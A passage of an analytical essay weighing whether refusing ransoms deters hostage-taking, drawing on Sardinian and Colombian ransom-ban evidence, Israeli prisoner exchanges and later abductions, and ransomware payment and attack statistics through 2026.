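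Their basic model gave a ratio of 1.11, with a margin of error from about 0.5 to more than 2, which is statistically indistinguishable from no effect. Because captivity had been getting longer for decades, they then added a time trend. The ratio rose to 3.07, with a margin of error from about 1.2 to 8, which suggests that the law made captivity shorter than it would have been under the trend alone.

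That result depends on assuming that captivity would have kept getting longer through the 1990s and 2000s. Only about 17 of the 134 kidnappings it rests on came after the law. Across Italy, according to Barbieri and Mete, average captivity rose from 49 days in the 1970s to 99 in the 1980s, then fell to 74 in the 1990s. This fall is consistent with the law having shortened captivity, but does not show that it did.

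After 1991, Sardinian kidnappings tended to either end within days or last around 200 days. Detotto and colleagues suggest that the freeze caused both, because some families and kidnappers settled before the authorities could act, while others took months to collect money through friends. This would explain why the senators thought captivity had lengthened, even though it had shortened on average in the adjusted model.

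The researchers tried to confirm this by testing whether the law made kidnappings of four days or less more common. They report a statistically significant increase, but the estimate is a decimal with 47 zeros before the first nonzero digit. An effect that small has no practical meaning, and the model probably had too few cases to produce a reliable estimate.

Quick settlements are also the easiest to hide, so police records probably miss some of them. Suppose there were 100 kidnappings a year before a law and police learned of 90. If the law cut the total to 80 but made families more secretive, so police learned of only 60, recorded kidnappings would fall by a third while actual kidnappings fell by a fifth. Barbieri and Mete write that families reported almost all Italian kidnappings, which limits this problem for the era as a whole, but the law gave families a new reason to keep quiet.

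The Sardinian study excludes 28 hostages who died, so it can't show whether the freeze made kidnapping deadlier. Barbieri and Mete found no marked change in the national death rate over time, apart from a brief rise in 1989. This is mildly reassuring, but their yearly series ends in 1995 and includes few cases after the law.

Other changes in Italian law do seem to have affected the number of deaths. In *Evidence of marginal deterrence*, Detotto, McCannon and Vannini (2015) found that in Italian kidnappings between 1960 and 2012, deaths became more common after the penalty for kidnapping rose, and less common after later increases in the penalty for murder. They argue that a kidnapper who already faces a very long sentence has less to lose by killing the hostage. A dead hostage also can't testify. Nieddu and colleagues used the same reasoning to oppose life sentences for kidnapping, and described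 the hostage as the most dangerous witness against a gang.

### Giuseppe Soffiantini

On June 17, 1997, three armed men kidnapped Giuseppe Soffiantini, a 62-year-old textile manufacturer, from his home near Brescia in northern Italy. In July his family received a photograph of him naked and badly bruised on the ground. In October a police inspector, Samuele Donatoni, took the place of the family's go-between at a ransom delivery. The Irish Times reports that the gang opened fire as soon as Donatoni stopped the car and began to get out, and that he died on the way to the hospital. Police arrested at least five of the kidnappers, but the others still held Soffiantini.

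The gang released him in February 1998, after 237 days. According to The Independent's *Hostage freed*, they had cut off part of both his ears and demanded 10 billion lire (about £3.4 million), and received half of it despite the freeze.

The case shows that kidnappers could still collect a large ransom six years after the law. The family may not have broken the law, since a magistrate could approve a payment. The source of the money hardly matters for deterrence, because other kidnappers could read that a gang had held out for eight months, mutilated its hostage and received five billion lire.

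The freeze may not be why the ransom halved, since kidnappers often settle for less than they first demand. Casella's kidnappers accepted an eighth of their opening demand as a first payment in 1988, before his family's accounts were frozen.

Kidnappers in Sardinia seized Silvia Melis, a 28-year-old mother, in February 1997. Police parked a caravan outside her father's house, filmed his movements and monitored his telephone, and he complained that they were watching him more closely than the kidnappers. Melis escaped in November, and her father said the family had not paid the two billion lire the gang wanted. That is consistent with the law working as intended, but because she escaped, nobody knows whether the family would eventually have paid.

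The two cases prompted Luigi Manconi, a Green senator, to propose making ransom payments legal again. He called the conflict between one life and the public good a "tragic choice" and said the life should come first. But payment did not guarantee safety. The Irish Times reported that 93 Italian hostages had died since 1969, including 47 for whom a ransom had been paid.

### Colombia's ten-month ban

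Colombia adopted its ban in January 1993, after more than a million citizens signed a petition for an anti-kidnapping law. Congreso de Colombia's *Ley 40 de 1993* (1993) set prison terms of 25 to 40 years for kidnapping for ransom. It also tried to close every route by which money could reach the kidnappers:

- **Negotiators and insurers.** Anyone who negotiated a ransom, acted as a go-between or helped to arrange ransom insurance faced one to two years in prison. Ransom insurance contracts were void.
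- **Families.** Prosecutors had to list the property of the hostage, the hostage's spouse or partner, and relatives as distant as uncles and nephews. The owners could go on using it, but outside ordinary business they needed permission to sell or mortgage it.
- **Banks.** Banks had to report unusual withdrawals by these people, and prosecutors had up to ten days to decide whether to allow them. Lending money for a ransom could lead to a heavy fine.
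- **Employers.** If a company's managers helped to pay a ransom for an employee, the government could cancel its public contracts. It could expel foreign subcontractors that did so.

The law also made it a crime not to report a kidnapping to the authorities. A family that wanted to pay therefore had to either report it, which would trigger controls on the family's property, or break the law by staying silent. Families that cooperated could negotiate a lighter arrangement with prosecutors, which gave them some reason to report.

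Officials disagreed about whether the law was working. In 1993 the acting inspector general, Mauricio Echeverry, told the Constitutional Court that the apparent decline in kidnappings was misleading. He thought kidnappers had changed their methods, more families were hiding the crime, and the law had frightened relatives more than criminals. He credited what success there had been to the armed forces and specialized anti-kidnapping units. He gave no count of unreported cases, so his claim is plausible but unproven.

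### The argument from necessity

On November 24, 1993, the court ruled on a challenge by a citizen, Alberto Zuleta Londoño. Corte Constitucional's *Sentencia No. C-542/93* (1993) relied mainly on necessity, a principle that excuses an otherwise criminal act if someone commits it to prevent a greater or more urgent harm. Colombia's penal code set out its conditions, and the court found that a family paying a ransom normally meets them all:

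1. The danger must be present or imminent. A hostage has already lost their liberty and may be killed at any time.
2. There must be no other way to avoid it. The authorities usually fail to free hostages, so paying is often the only way.
3. The person acting must not have caused the danger. The kidnappers did.
4. That person must have no legal duty to face the danger. Soldiers and police have such a duty, but civilians do not.

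The court held that Congress could not make an exception to this defense by ordinary law, as it usually can with the penal code, because the defense rests on constitutional rights to life and liberty. The state exists to protect those rights, and when it fails, it can't punish people for protecting themselves. The constitution also requires citizens to help others whose lives are in danger, and the court considered paying a ransom a way of fulfilling that duty.

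The law's supporters said the public interest should come first. The court accepted that the public interest could justify limits on property, but not the sacrifice of someone's life without their consent. It cited the philosopher Immanuel Kant's principle that people are ends in themselves and that nobody should use them merely as a means. On this view, the ban used the hostage as a means of discouraging future kidnappers.

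The court called it a half-truth that paying a ransom harms society. It reasoned that the hostage is in danger now, while others will be harmed only if the authorities fail to stop the next kidnapping. This is the weakest step in the argument, because if each payment leads to more kidnappings, the later victims are as real as the present one. The state's failure to protect them doesn't make the payment harmless. But the court could still hold that the state may not make one family bear the burden of protecting everyone else.

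Vladimiro Naranjo Mesa, a judge who dissented in part, argued that life is inviolable but not an absolute right, since every right has limits. He wrote that necessity justifies sacrificing only a lesser good to save a greater one, and that the safety of society as a whole is the greater good. He also disputed the claim about using hostages as a means. A state that blocks a ransom, he said, intends to protect the public and merely accepts the danger to the hostage. He objected that a family that pays directly gives the kidnappers what they want, with no certainty of a release. He believed the law had been effective but offered no figures.

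The court struck down the controls on families' property, bank withdrawals and loans. It upheld the penalties for negotiators, officials and companies, except when they acted out of necessity or had another recognized justification. That exception covers almost everyone who pays to save a hostage, so the ban could do little to deter kidnappers. Go-betweens seeking a profit could still be punished. The court also kept the ban on ransom insurance, because insurers act for profit and can't claim necessity.

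### Kidnapping before and after the ruling

In *Análisis de series de tiempo del secuestro en Colombia*, Rubio and Vaughan (2007) analyzed monthly police and government data from 1965 to 2003. Recorded kidnappings averaged about 25 a month in the 1980s, 141 in the 1990s and 244 from 2000 to mid-2003. Rubio and Vaughan used a statistical filter to separate the trend from monthly fluctuations. The trend reached a peak in May 1991, fell until November 1994, and then rose to its highest point in January 2000.

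Kidnappings had been falling for 20 months when the law took effect, and they kept falling for a year after the court struck down its main provisions. This makes it hard to credit the law with the decline or blame the ruling for the later increase. Kidnappers might have taken a year to react to the ruling, and the filter can shift turning points by some months. But the largest increase came much later, with targeted kidnappings of private individuals rising from an average of about 88 a month from 1992 to 1997 to 194 a month from 1998 to mid-2003.

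The country's civil conflict is a better explanation for that increase. Two left-wing guerrilla armies, the FARC and the ELN, carried out more than half of the kidnappings whose perpetrators are known or suspected. They also set up roadblocks and seized travelers without planning whom to take. From October 1998 to February 2002, the government kept its forces out of a large zone to allow peace talks with the FARC. Kidnappings were especially frequent in those years, but the increase began before the zone existed, so the zone can't have started it.

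The Centro Nacional de Memoria Histórica's *Una verdad secuestrada* combined seven sources and identified 39,058 people kidnapped between 1970 and 2010. Its figures for the later years show a rise and then a steep fall:

| Year | People kidnapped |
|---|---|
| 1996 | 1,282 |
| 1998 | 3,288 |
| 2000 | 3,547 |
| 2002 | 3,306 |
| 2003 | 2,303 |
| 2005 | 1,283 |
| 2010 | 1,252 |

The size of the fall depends on what counts as kidnapping. The government's figures fell much further than the center's, from 3,572 in 2000 to 213 in 2009, a year in which the center counted 1,251. Colombia changed its legal definition of kidnapping 16 times during the 40 years, so the center used its own definition to make the years comparable. Victims or others filed complaints in only 28,477 of the center's cases, about 73 percent, so families were hiding many kidnappings even when they could lawfully pay.

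Kidnappings fell most sharply after President Álvaro Uribe took office in August 2002 and sent the army and police to retake roads and territory from the guerrillas. Annual spending to combat kidnapping reached about 130 billion pesos. The timing supports the government's claim that its security campaign caused the drop, though it doesn't show which part of the campaign mattered most. Colombia cut kidnapping by about two-thirds, on the more cautious count, while the court's ruling still protected families who paid.

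Kidnappers in Colombia had long faced little risk of conviction. The center found convictions in 8 percent of its cases, while Nieddu and colleagues reported 41 percent for Italy. A Colombian payment ban would therefore have had to stop nearly all ransoms to make kidnapping unprofitable, and families had strong reasons to evade the ban.

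## Israel's prisoner exchanges and the abductions that followed

Israel has freed thousands of prisoners to recover a small number of captives, and the groups it fights have openly seized people to trade them. The exchanges probably encouraged some later abductions, but nobody can say how many, because the same kinds of groups took Israelis hostage before the largest exchanges and kept doing so when Israel refused to deal.

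### What Israel gave up

| Date | Returned to Israel | Released by Israel |
|---|---|---|
| November 1983 | 6 soldiers | about 4,500 detainees and 100 prisoners |
| May 1985 (Jibril deal) | 3 soldiers | 1,150 prisoners |
| January 2004 | 1 civilian, bodies of 3 soldiers | about 430 prisoners, 59 bodies |
| July 2008 | bodies of 2 soldiers | 5 prisoners, about 199 bodies |
| October–December 2011 (Shalit deal) | 1 soldier | 1,027 prisoners |
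| November 2023 | 81 hostages | 240 prisoners |
| January–February 2025 | 25 living captives, 8 bodies | 1,800 to 2,000 prisoners and detainees |
| October 2025 | 20 living hostages, and later most of the remaining bodies | almost 2,000 prisoners and detainees, and later some bodies |

Hamas, the Palestinian Islamist group that ruled Gaza, also released 24 foreigners in November 2023 and five Thais in early 2025, separately from the exchanges for Israelis.

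The number of people Israel released for each captured soldier fell from about 750 in 1983 to 383 in 1985, then rose to 1,027 in 2011. But Schweitzer (2012) points out in *A Mixed Blessing* that most of those freed in 1983 were minor figures whom Israel had rounded up during its invasion of Lebanon. He counts 80 prisoners with "blood on their hands" in the 1985 exchange, about 27 for each soldier, and 454 in the 2011 exchange, all for one soldier, Gilad Shalit.

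Israel later freed fewer prisoners serving life sentences for each hostage. It released 303 of them for Shalit alone. In October 2025 it released about 250, according to Jewish Insider (2026), or roughly 12 for each living hostage. Hamas had far more hostages to trade by then, and two years of war had weakened it.

The Shalit talks took five and a half years, and both sides abandoned positions they had called final. By March 2009 Israel had accepted 325 of the 450 names Hamas wanted. The other 125 included the planners of the deadliest bombings. Hamas eventually dropped its demand for at least 50 of those and let Israel expel 206 prisoners to Gaza or abroad. Israel agreed to free Arab citizens of Israel, which it had previously refused to do. Benjamin Netanyahu, the prime minister who approved the deal, had been one of the harshest critics of the 1985 exchange.

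### The abductions

The clearest case of one exchange leading to another abduction involves Hezbollah, the Lebanese Shia movement. In October 2000 it seized three soldiers on the border and a businessman, Elhanan Tenenbaum, whom it had lured to Dubai for a drug deal. In 2004 Israel released prisoners in exchange for Tenenbaum and the soldiers' bodies, but it kept Samir Kuntar, a Lebanese man serving life for several murders. Hezbollah's leader, Hassan Nasrallah, promised to free him. On July 12, 2006, Hezbollah raided the border again and took two soldiers, Ehud Goldwasser and Eldad Regev. Nasrallah said that only an exchange would bring them back, and in 2008 Israel released Kuntar and four other prisoners in return for the two soldiers' bodies.

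The 2006 raid also started a war that killed more than 1,000 people in Lebanon. Nasrallah said that August that he would not have ordered the raid if he had known what would follow. Hezbollah is not known to have abducted an Israeli soldier since, although the 2008 exchange rewarded it for the 2006 abductions. The prospect of another war may have deterred it, much as the FBI's pursuit deterred American kidnappers in the 1930s.

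Hamas and two smaller groups captured the Israeli soldier Gilad Shalit on June 25, 2006, after tunneling into Israel from Gaza. They first demanded the release of women and minors from Israeli prisons. On June 12, 2014, Hamas members in the West Bank picked up three hitchhiking Israeli teenagers and soon shot them. A senior Hamas official, Saleh al-Arouri, said the aim was to help prisoners on hunger strike. During the Gaza war that summer, Hamas took the bodies of two soldiers and kept them for bargaining.

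On October 7, 2023, Hamas and its allies killed about 1,200 people in southern Israel and took 251 hostages to Gaza. Al-Arouri said that day that Hamas had enough captives to free every Palestinian in Israeli prisons. Hamas said in a January 2024 statement that one purpose of the attack was to capture soldiers for an exchange, although most of the hostages were civilians.

### Did the exchanges cause later abductions?

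The captors' own words are the most direct evidence that the exchanges encouraged more abductions. Schweitzer writes that Hamas's negotiators knew the earlier exchanges well and used the Jibril deal as their model. In January 2012 he warned that Palestinians had learned from the Shalit deal that abduction was the only way to free the almost 5,000 prisoners still in Israeli jails. He thought this could prove worse than any attacks the released prisoners might carry out. He made that prediction before the abductions of 2014 and 2023, so it did not rely on hindsight.

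However, captors' statements are imperfect evidence of motive. Freeing prisoners is a popular cause among Palestinians, so Hamas had reason to emphasize it whatever its main aim was. Hamas also cited the blockade of Gaza and Israeli conduct at the al-Aqsa mosque in Jerusalem as reasons for the October 7 attack. Capturing hostages to trade for prisoners would not have required killing hundreds of civilians.

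Abductions also happened when Israel refused to exchange prisoners. At the Munich Olympics in 1972, Black September demanded more than 200 prisoners, and Israel refused. Other Palestinian gunmen still took hostages at Maalot two years later. In December 1992 Hamas kidnapped a border policeman, Nissim Toledano, and demanded the release of its founder, Ahmed Yassin. Israel refused, and Hamas killed Toledano. In October 1994 it kidnapped a soldier, Nachshon Wachsman, and demanded Yassin and about 200 others. Israel attempted a commando rescue instead of releasing them, and Wachsman and one of the commandos died.

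These refusals are weaker evidence against deterrence than they seem. By 1992 every Palestinian group knew about the Jibril deal, so Hamas could reasonably hope that Israel would give in again. Israel had let hostages die at Munich but was prepared to trade at Maalot, and a kidnapper who has seen both can't tell which to expect. A consistent refusal might have deterred more kidnappings, but Israel never kept one up long enough to test this.

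There are also too few cases to tell from their timing whether exchanges encourage abductions. The abductions described in this section, together with Hezbollah's capture of two soldiers in February 1986, fall in seven years between 1986 and 2023, or about one year in every five or six. At that rate, an abduction would follow an exchange within three years about 40 percent of the time, even if exchanges had no effect. The gap of less than three years between the Shalit deal and the 2014 kidnapping is therefore weak evidence by itself.

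Hamas's gains from October 7 are also hard to measure. The three exchanges that followed freed about 4,000 people, but Israel had detained well over half of them during the war and would probably never have arrested many of those without the attack. Gaza's health authorities had counted more than 47,000 dead by February 2025, according to Michigan Public (2025). If Hamas's leaders foresaw destruction on that scale, expecting fewer prisoners in return for each hostage would probably not have stopped them. If they did not, the success of the Shalit deal may have made the attack seem more worthwhile than it was.

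### Released prisoners who returned to violence

An exchange can also cause harm by freeing people who then carry out attacks. Yahya Sinwar was serving four life sentences when he was released in the Shalit deal. He became the leader of Hamas in Gaza in 2017, and Israel describes him as one of the masterminds of the October 7 attack. If the attack would not have happened without him, the deal that saved one soldier led to about 1,200 deaths in Israel that day. But Hamas had other commanders who wanted a large attack, and nobody can establish what they would have done under a different leader.

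Individual killings are easier to trace. Israel Hayom's *A question of cost* (2021) reports that Ziyad Awad killed a man named Mizrahi after going free in the Shalit deal. Awad had been in prison for murdering four Palestinians who had collaborated with Israel. Mizrahi's widow, Hadas, had opposed the exchange. Aladdin Al-Bazian went free in 1985, and police arrested him for a murder the next year. Tepler and Marcus report in *Israel Releases Same Terrorist Murderer for Third Time in Latest Hostage Deal* that Israel has since released him in two more exchanges.

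Estimates of how many prisoners return to violence vary widely:

| Group | Estimate | Equivalent for the 1,027 freed in 2011 |
|---|---|---|
| Defense Ministry sample of those freed in 1985 | 114 of 238 (48%) returned to terrorism | about 490 |
| Security service chief's forecast in 2011 | 60% would return to terrorism | about 620 |
| The same forecast | 12% would return to prison | about 120 |
| Later study of those freed in 2011 | over a third returned to terrorism | over 340 |

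The first three figures come from The Algemeiner's *‘The Terrorists You Free Today Will Return to Murdering Jews’* (2020), and the last from Legal Insurrection's *Study*, a blog post reporting someone else's work. Both publications campaign against such releases. Yoram Cohen, who made the forecast as head of the Shin Bet security service, nonetheless supported the Shalit deal.

Much of the disagreement is probably about definitions. "Returning to terrorism" could mean killing someone, sending money or rejoining a banned organization, and Cohen's own figures differ fivefold depending on whether it is measured by a return to prison. Some prisoners would also have gone free soon anyway. Israel alone chose the 550 people it released in the second stage of the Shalit deal, and most had short sentences or little time left to serve. None of these estimates provides the useful figure, which is the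 number of extra attacks that early release made possible.

Israel tried to reduce the danger by attaching conditions to the releases. Some released prisoners had to report regularly to the police, those expelled to Gaza could return home only after years of good behavior, and anyone who reoffended would have to serve the rest of the old sentence. Schweitzer expected these conditions to discourage some of them from reoffending.

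Expulsion also let prisoners organize attacks from a place where Israel could not easily arrest them. Israeli investigators concluded that a man expelled to Gaza in the Shalit deal had sent the money for the 2014 kidnapping. A Library of Congress study of the law on exchanges, *Israel* (Levush, 2014), quotes a *Haaretz* report that in the two years after the deal the Shin Bet stopped about 80 West Bank attacks, including kidnappings, that released prisoners had planned.

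After the 2014 kidnapping, Israel rearrested dozens of people it had freed for Shalit. It released 47 of them again in the exchange of early 2025. Rearresting freed prisoners may keep dangerous people in custody, but it also gives Hamas more prisoners to recover.

### Attempts to set limits in advance

In July 2008, after Hezbollah returned the bodies of Goldwasser and Regev, Defense Minister Ehud Barak asked Meir Shamgar, a retired Supreme Court president, to draw up principles for future negotiations. Shamgar's committee decided its rules would not apply to Shalit, who was still captive. It reported in January 2012, less than three months after he came home. Barak said that Israel had to stop "the slippery slope" it had been on since the Jibril deal.

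The report is secret, but its main points leaked to journalists. It recommended that Israel trade only a handful of prisoners for a living captive and only bodies for bodies, according to Ynet's *New coordinator supports, while PM delays Shamgar report on captives*. The committee also wanted the defense minister to take over negotiations from the prime minister. That might have made refusal easier, since a prime minister faces the captive's family and the voters directly.

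The security cabinet discussed the recommendations in June 2014, a week before Hamas members kidnapped the three teenagers. Netanyahu asked for another discussion, but it never took place. More than eight years later, the State Comptroller's *Prime Minister's Office Engagement with the Coordinator for Captives and Missing Persons* (2023) found that no government had made any decision on the recommendations. Nine months after the auditors submitted that finding, Hamas took 251 hostages, and Israel had no agreed policy on what it would give in exchange for them.

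The secrecy also limited what the report could achieve. In 2018 the chief military censor told a court that publishing it could harm national security (Harel, 2018, *IDF warns*). Kidnappers who know the most a government will concede can demand exactly that. But by Schelling's reasoning, a limit can't deter kidnappers who don't know about it or bind a government that never adopted it.

Bereaved families asked the Supreme Court to impose fixed rules, and it refused. In one ruling, the judges said it would be hard to bind the government to strict criteria when nobody could foresee the cases it would face. The same difficulty can lead governments to break no-concessions pledges in Lapan and Sandler's model, and the court treated it as a reason not to impose one.

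The Knesset, Israel's parliament, passed two laws on prisoner releases in 2014. The July law restricted releases for political or security reasons but expressly allowed them in exchange for hostages, bodies or information. It also made rearrest easier. The November law let judges classify a murder as exceptionally severe, which barred the government from freeing the murderer in a political deal and prevented parole from shortening the sentence to less than 40 years. But the president kept the power to pardon, and the law did not cover people already sentenced. Neither law prevented Israel from releasing about 250 prisoners with life sentences in October 2025.

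Jenkins opposed such laws. In The Times of Israel's *Shunning hostage-takers does nothing to discourage them, expert says* (2014), he argued that legislators would not set in advance how many troops a government could send into battle. If 1,027 prisoners were too many, he asked, would the law allow 935, 206 or 14? His objection works better against a numerical limit than against a ban on trading certain prisoners, which leaves less room for haggling.

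The Knesset adopted such rules in March 2026, making death the default sentence for West Bank Palestinians whom military courts convict of deadly terrorist attacks and barring the government from freeing or exchanging anyone sentenced to death. Supporters argue that executions reduce the incentive to take hostages because there would be no prisoners to trade, according to Unpacked's *Israel’s new death penalty law*. RSIS (2026), a research institute in Singapore, links support for tougher measures to past exchanges, including the Shalit deal.

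The law is not retroactive, so it does not apply to prisoners Israel already holds. It also faces a court challenge. The law could encourage kidnappings. Israel has executed nobody since the Nazi official Adolf Eichmann in 1962, so prisoners sentenced to death could spend years in prison while their organizations tried to take hostages to exchange for them. Captors could also kill a hostage in revenge for an execution.

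On May 11, 2026, the Knesset voted 93 to 0 to create a special tribunal for the October 7 attackers, according to IBAHRI's *Israel* (2026), a statement by international lawyers condemning the law. The law also bans releasing suspects or convicts in prisoner exchanges, but reports differ on whom the ban covers. According to *Israel passes law establishing military tribunal for Oct 7 perpetrators*, it covers anyone suspected, accused or convicted of taking part in the attack. Ynet's *Knesset passes law to try Oct. 7 terrorists in historic trials* describes a narrower ban that covers people sentenced to death or charged with a capital offense.

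The May ban is probably more credible than the March one, which passed 62 to 48. But both are ordinary laws, and a later Knesset could repeal either to save a hostage. Majorities also change. In November 2026, a newly elected Knesset voted down, 62 to 51, a bill against returning dead attackers' bodies to their families, as IsraelInfo's *«Блок перемен» работает* reported.

### The Hannibal directive

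The army's most drastic measure was the Hannibal directive, which was meant to ensure that there would be no captive to bargain over. The army drafted it in mid-1986, a few months after Hezbollah captured two soldiers in Lebanon. The order, which Levush quotes from press reports, made stopping a capture the main mission "even at the cost of hitting or wounding our soldiers".

In theory, this deters abductions by making them less likely to produce anything worth trading. But Israel also trades prisoners for bodies. It released Kuntar in exchange for two dead soldiers, so even a soldier killed by his own side's fire could still be worth a great deal to his captors. Shamgar's proposal to trade only bodies for bodies would have ruled out such exchanges.

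The directive could also kill bystanders. When Hamas fighters took Lieutenant Hadar Goldin in Rafah on August 1, 2014, Israeli forces bombarded the area, killing at least 135 civilians over four days by Amnesty International's estimate. The army withdrew the directive in 2016, but *Haaretz* reported in 2024 that commanders had given Hannibal orders at several places on October 7, 2023. The hostages that day included civilians, who had not accepted the risks of military service.

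### The case for exchange

Israel drafts most Jewish men and women at 18. Schweitzer describes an unwritten contract in which the state promises conscripts and their parents that it will do everything it can to bring the soldiers home. He thinks the promise is invaluable because it sustains soldiers' willingness to risk their lives. When the Knesset debated the November 2014 law, opponents warned that it would damage morale for this reason. No one appears to have measured the effect, but a state that relies on conscripts has more to lose from breaking that promise than one whose captured citizens are mostly travelers and journalists.

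Jewish law also treats ransoming captives as a basic obligation, but the Mishnah, a legal code from about the year 200, forbids paying more than a captive is worth. One reason later rabbis considered for this limit was that high ransoms would encourage more kidnapping. Both sides of the Israeli debate can therefore appeal to the same tradition.

Exchanges have also saved far more hostages than force has. Soldiers rescued eight of the October 7 hostages alive, while the three exchanges and the releases that accompanied them brought back about 150. Gershon Baskin, the Israeli who ran the secret channel to Hamas for the Shalit deal, told Michigan Public that he had no regrets, because "Shalit was saved."

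The United States accepts a similar duty to its soldiers and has traded prisoners for civilians too. Jenkins defended the Bergdahl exchange as normal between enemies at war. He also told The Times of Israel that no American court had convicted the five Taliban prisoners. That defense does not apply to the later exchanges with Russia, in which Washington gave up convicted criminals for civilians. In December 2022 it freed the arms dealer Viktor Bout for the basketball player Brittney Griner. Less than four months later, Russia arrested the journalist Evan Gershkovich. He came home in August 2024 in an exchange of 24 people, for which Germany released Vadim Krasikov, a Russian assassin serving a life sentence. Washington can say that it kept its no-concessions rule, which does not cover people held by foreign states. But a government that wants one of its agents back can see that arresting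 an American may work. As in Israel, the order of events is consistent with the claim that one exchange encouraged the next arrest, but does not prove it.

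## Ransomware data: have attacks fallen as fewer victims pay?

Israel has made too few prisoner exchanges to support firm statistical conclusions, but ransomware gangs claim thousands of victims a year. By the longest-running measure, the share of victims who pay has dropped by about three-quarters since 2019, without any general ban on payment. Attacks have not fallen. Gangs named more than twice as many victims in early 2026 as two years earlier, and they still collect over $800 million a year. This is weaker evidence against the theory that refusing to pay deters attacks than it seems, because ransoms grew while the payment rate fell, and a typical attack probably still earns far more than it costs.

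### Payment rates and totals since 2019

The longest record comes from Coveware, a company that negotiates with gangs and helps victims recover. The share of its cases in which the client paid fell from 85 percent in the first quarter of 2019 to 37 percent in the last quarter of 2022, according to Coveware's *Improved Security and Backups Result in Record Low Number of Ransomware Payments* (2023). Veeam's *Inside the Economics of Cyber Extortion* (2026) reports that this share reached a record low of 19 percent in the second quarter of 2026. It rose slightly in the third quarter, though nearly 80 percent of incidents still ended without a payment, according to Coveware's *The Silent Ransom Group Leak Shows Why Paying for Silence Fails* (2026).

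Veeam owns Coveware and sells backup software, so it gains when customers believe that backups work and paying doesn't. It cautions that the data reflect "observed casework, not a representative market sample". A company that hires Coveware has expert help and may find it easier to refuse to pay than one facing a gang alone.

Chainalysis, which traces cryptocurrency, totals the payments to wallets it has linked to ransomware gangs. The table shows these totals alongside Coveware's yearly averages. The totals come from IBM's *Ransomware payouts hit all-time high, but that’s not the whole story* and The Record's *Ransomware payments dropped in 2025 as attack numbers reached record levels*, and the averages come from an earlier edition of Veeam's *Inside the Economics of Cyber Extortion*.

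| Year | Coveware: share of clients who paid | Chainalysis: ransoms received |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 77% | not given |
| 2020 | 70% | not given |
| 2021 | 49% | $983 million |
| 2022 | 41% | $567 million |
| 2023 | 37% | $1.1 billion |
| 2024 | 30% | $892 million |
| 2025 | 24% | $820 million so far |

Chainalysis misses payments to wallets it has not yet identified, so its totals grow over time. Its first counts for 2024 and 2025 were almost the same, at $813 million and $820 million, and it expects the 2025 figure to reach about $900 million. The apparent 8 percent drop in 2025 comes from comparing the first count for 2025 with an updated total for 2024. TRM Labs, a rival tracing company, also found that payments held steady in 2025, at around $850 million, according to Crowdfund Insider's *Ransomware Activity Continues to Expand But Payments to Bad Actors Stagnated* (2026).

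The yearly totals don't follow the payment rate closely. They fell by 42 percent in 2022 and almost doubled in 2023, while the payment rate fell slightly in both years. IBM attributes the 2022 fall to a drop in attacks and the 2023 rise to a surge in them, so something other than victims' willingness to pay probably drove both changes.

### How many victims really pay

Payment rates are much higher in surveys. The security company Sophos (2026) found that 48 percent of victims whose data had been encrypted paid, close to the average of the past four years. State and local governments paid most often, at 72 percent. Proofpoint, another security company, put the global rate at 54 percent, according to SC Media's *Ransomware payments fail to prevent repeat attacks, new data shows* (2026). *Ransomware Payments and Insurance Have Created a Market That Will Not Stop* (Trent, 2026) cites Verizon's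 yearly study of data breaches, which found that only 31 percent paid.

Sophos's 48 percent covers only victims whose data was encrypted, while Coveware also counts those who suffered only data theft, but this difference can't explain the gap. Coveware's *Why Zero-Day Downstream Mass Data Extortion Campaigns are Losing Their Bite* (2026) reports that in the last quarter of 2025, 68 percent of the company's cases involved encryption and about 25 percent of the data-theft-only victims paid. Since the overall rate was 20 percent, only about 18 percent of the victims with encrypted data can have paid. The two companies probably observe different kinds of victims.

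If Sophos is right, the payment rate has hardly changed in four years, and attackers have had no recent fall to respond to. Data from GuidePoint, a security company that also negotiates with gangs, support Coveware's. *Fewer Ransomware Victims Pay. Those Who Do Pay More, GuidePoint Finds* (Hinton, 2026) reports that the share of GuidePoint's clients who paid fell from 50 percent in the third quarter of 2025 to just under 21 percent a year later. But GuidePoint handled only 29 negotiations in the later quarter, so one more payment would have raised the rate by over three percentage points. The payment rate has probably fallen, but the fall may be smaller among victims who never hire a negotiator.

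### Have attacks increased?

Nobody can count every ransomware attack, so most trackers count the victims that gangs name on leak sites, where they threaten to publish stolen data. Check Point Research's *The State of Ransomware Q1 2026* (2026) reports 977 victims in the first quarter of 2024 and 2,122 in the same quarter of 2026. GuidePoint's count reached a record 2,760 in the third quarter of 2026.

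Growth in ransomware attacks may have slowed. Bitdefender counted 4,641 claimed attacks in the first half of 2026, only 6 percent more than a year earlier, according to Inside IT's *35 Schweizer Ransomware-Opfer im ersten Halbjahr* (2026).

Leak sites mostly list victims who have not paid, so the lists grow when more victims refuse, even if the number of attacks stays the same. Suppose gangs attack 1,000 organizations and list everyone who refuses. They would list 720 at Coveware's payment rate of 28 percent for early 2024, and 770 at its rate of 23 percent for early 2026. That is a 7 percent increase, while Check Point's count rose by 117 percent.

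The correction is much larger with Chainalysis's own payment rate, which fell from 63.8 percent in 2024 to 28 percent in 2025, according to Computing's *Ransomware payments at record low*. The share of victims refusing to pay would then have doubled in a year, and since claimed attacks rose by only 50 percent, the true number of attacks would have fallen by a quarter. This probably did not happen, because neither Coveware nor Sophos reports such a sudden change in behavior.

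Gangs also exaggerate their attacks. Google Cloud notes that Funksec ran the busiest leak site in December 2024 and January 2025, but that many of its attacks were minor thefts from websites.

Insurance claims don't depend on what criminals post. The insurer Cowbell saw 45 percent more ransomware attacks in 2025, according to Insurance Journal's *Cyber Ransom Attacks Up, but Payments Headed Down on Better Preparedness* (2026). Some of that increase could come from new customers, but it supports the view that attacks became more common.

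### Why gangs kept attacking

A gang's expected takings from an attack depend on the size of the ransom as much as on the payment rate. In early 2019, 85 percent of Coveware's clients paid, and the average payment was $12,762, so a gang could expect about $10,800 from each attack. In the last quarter of 2025, only 20 percent paid, but the average payment was $591,988, so the expected takings were about $118,000, roughly eleven times as much. Coveware's clients may have become larger over those years, but that is unlikely to account for all of the growth.

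Some victims may also have refused to pay because gangs demanded more, as in Cartwright and colleagues' model of a gang that can't tell its victims apart. The payment rate would then have fallen even if victims were no more determined to resist.

More recently, the return on an attack seems to have fallen. If payments in 2025 were between 8 percent lower and 1 percent higher than in 2024, and claimed attacks rose by half, then gangs earned roughly 33 to 39 percent less per claimed attack. That should have discouraged some gangs.

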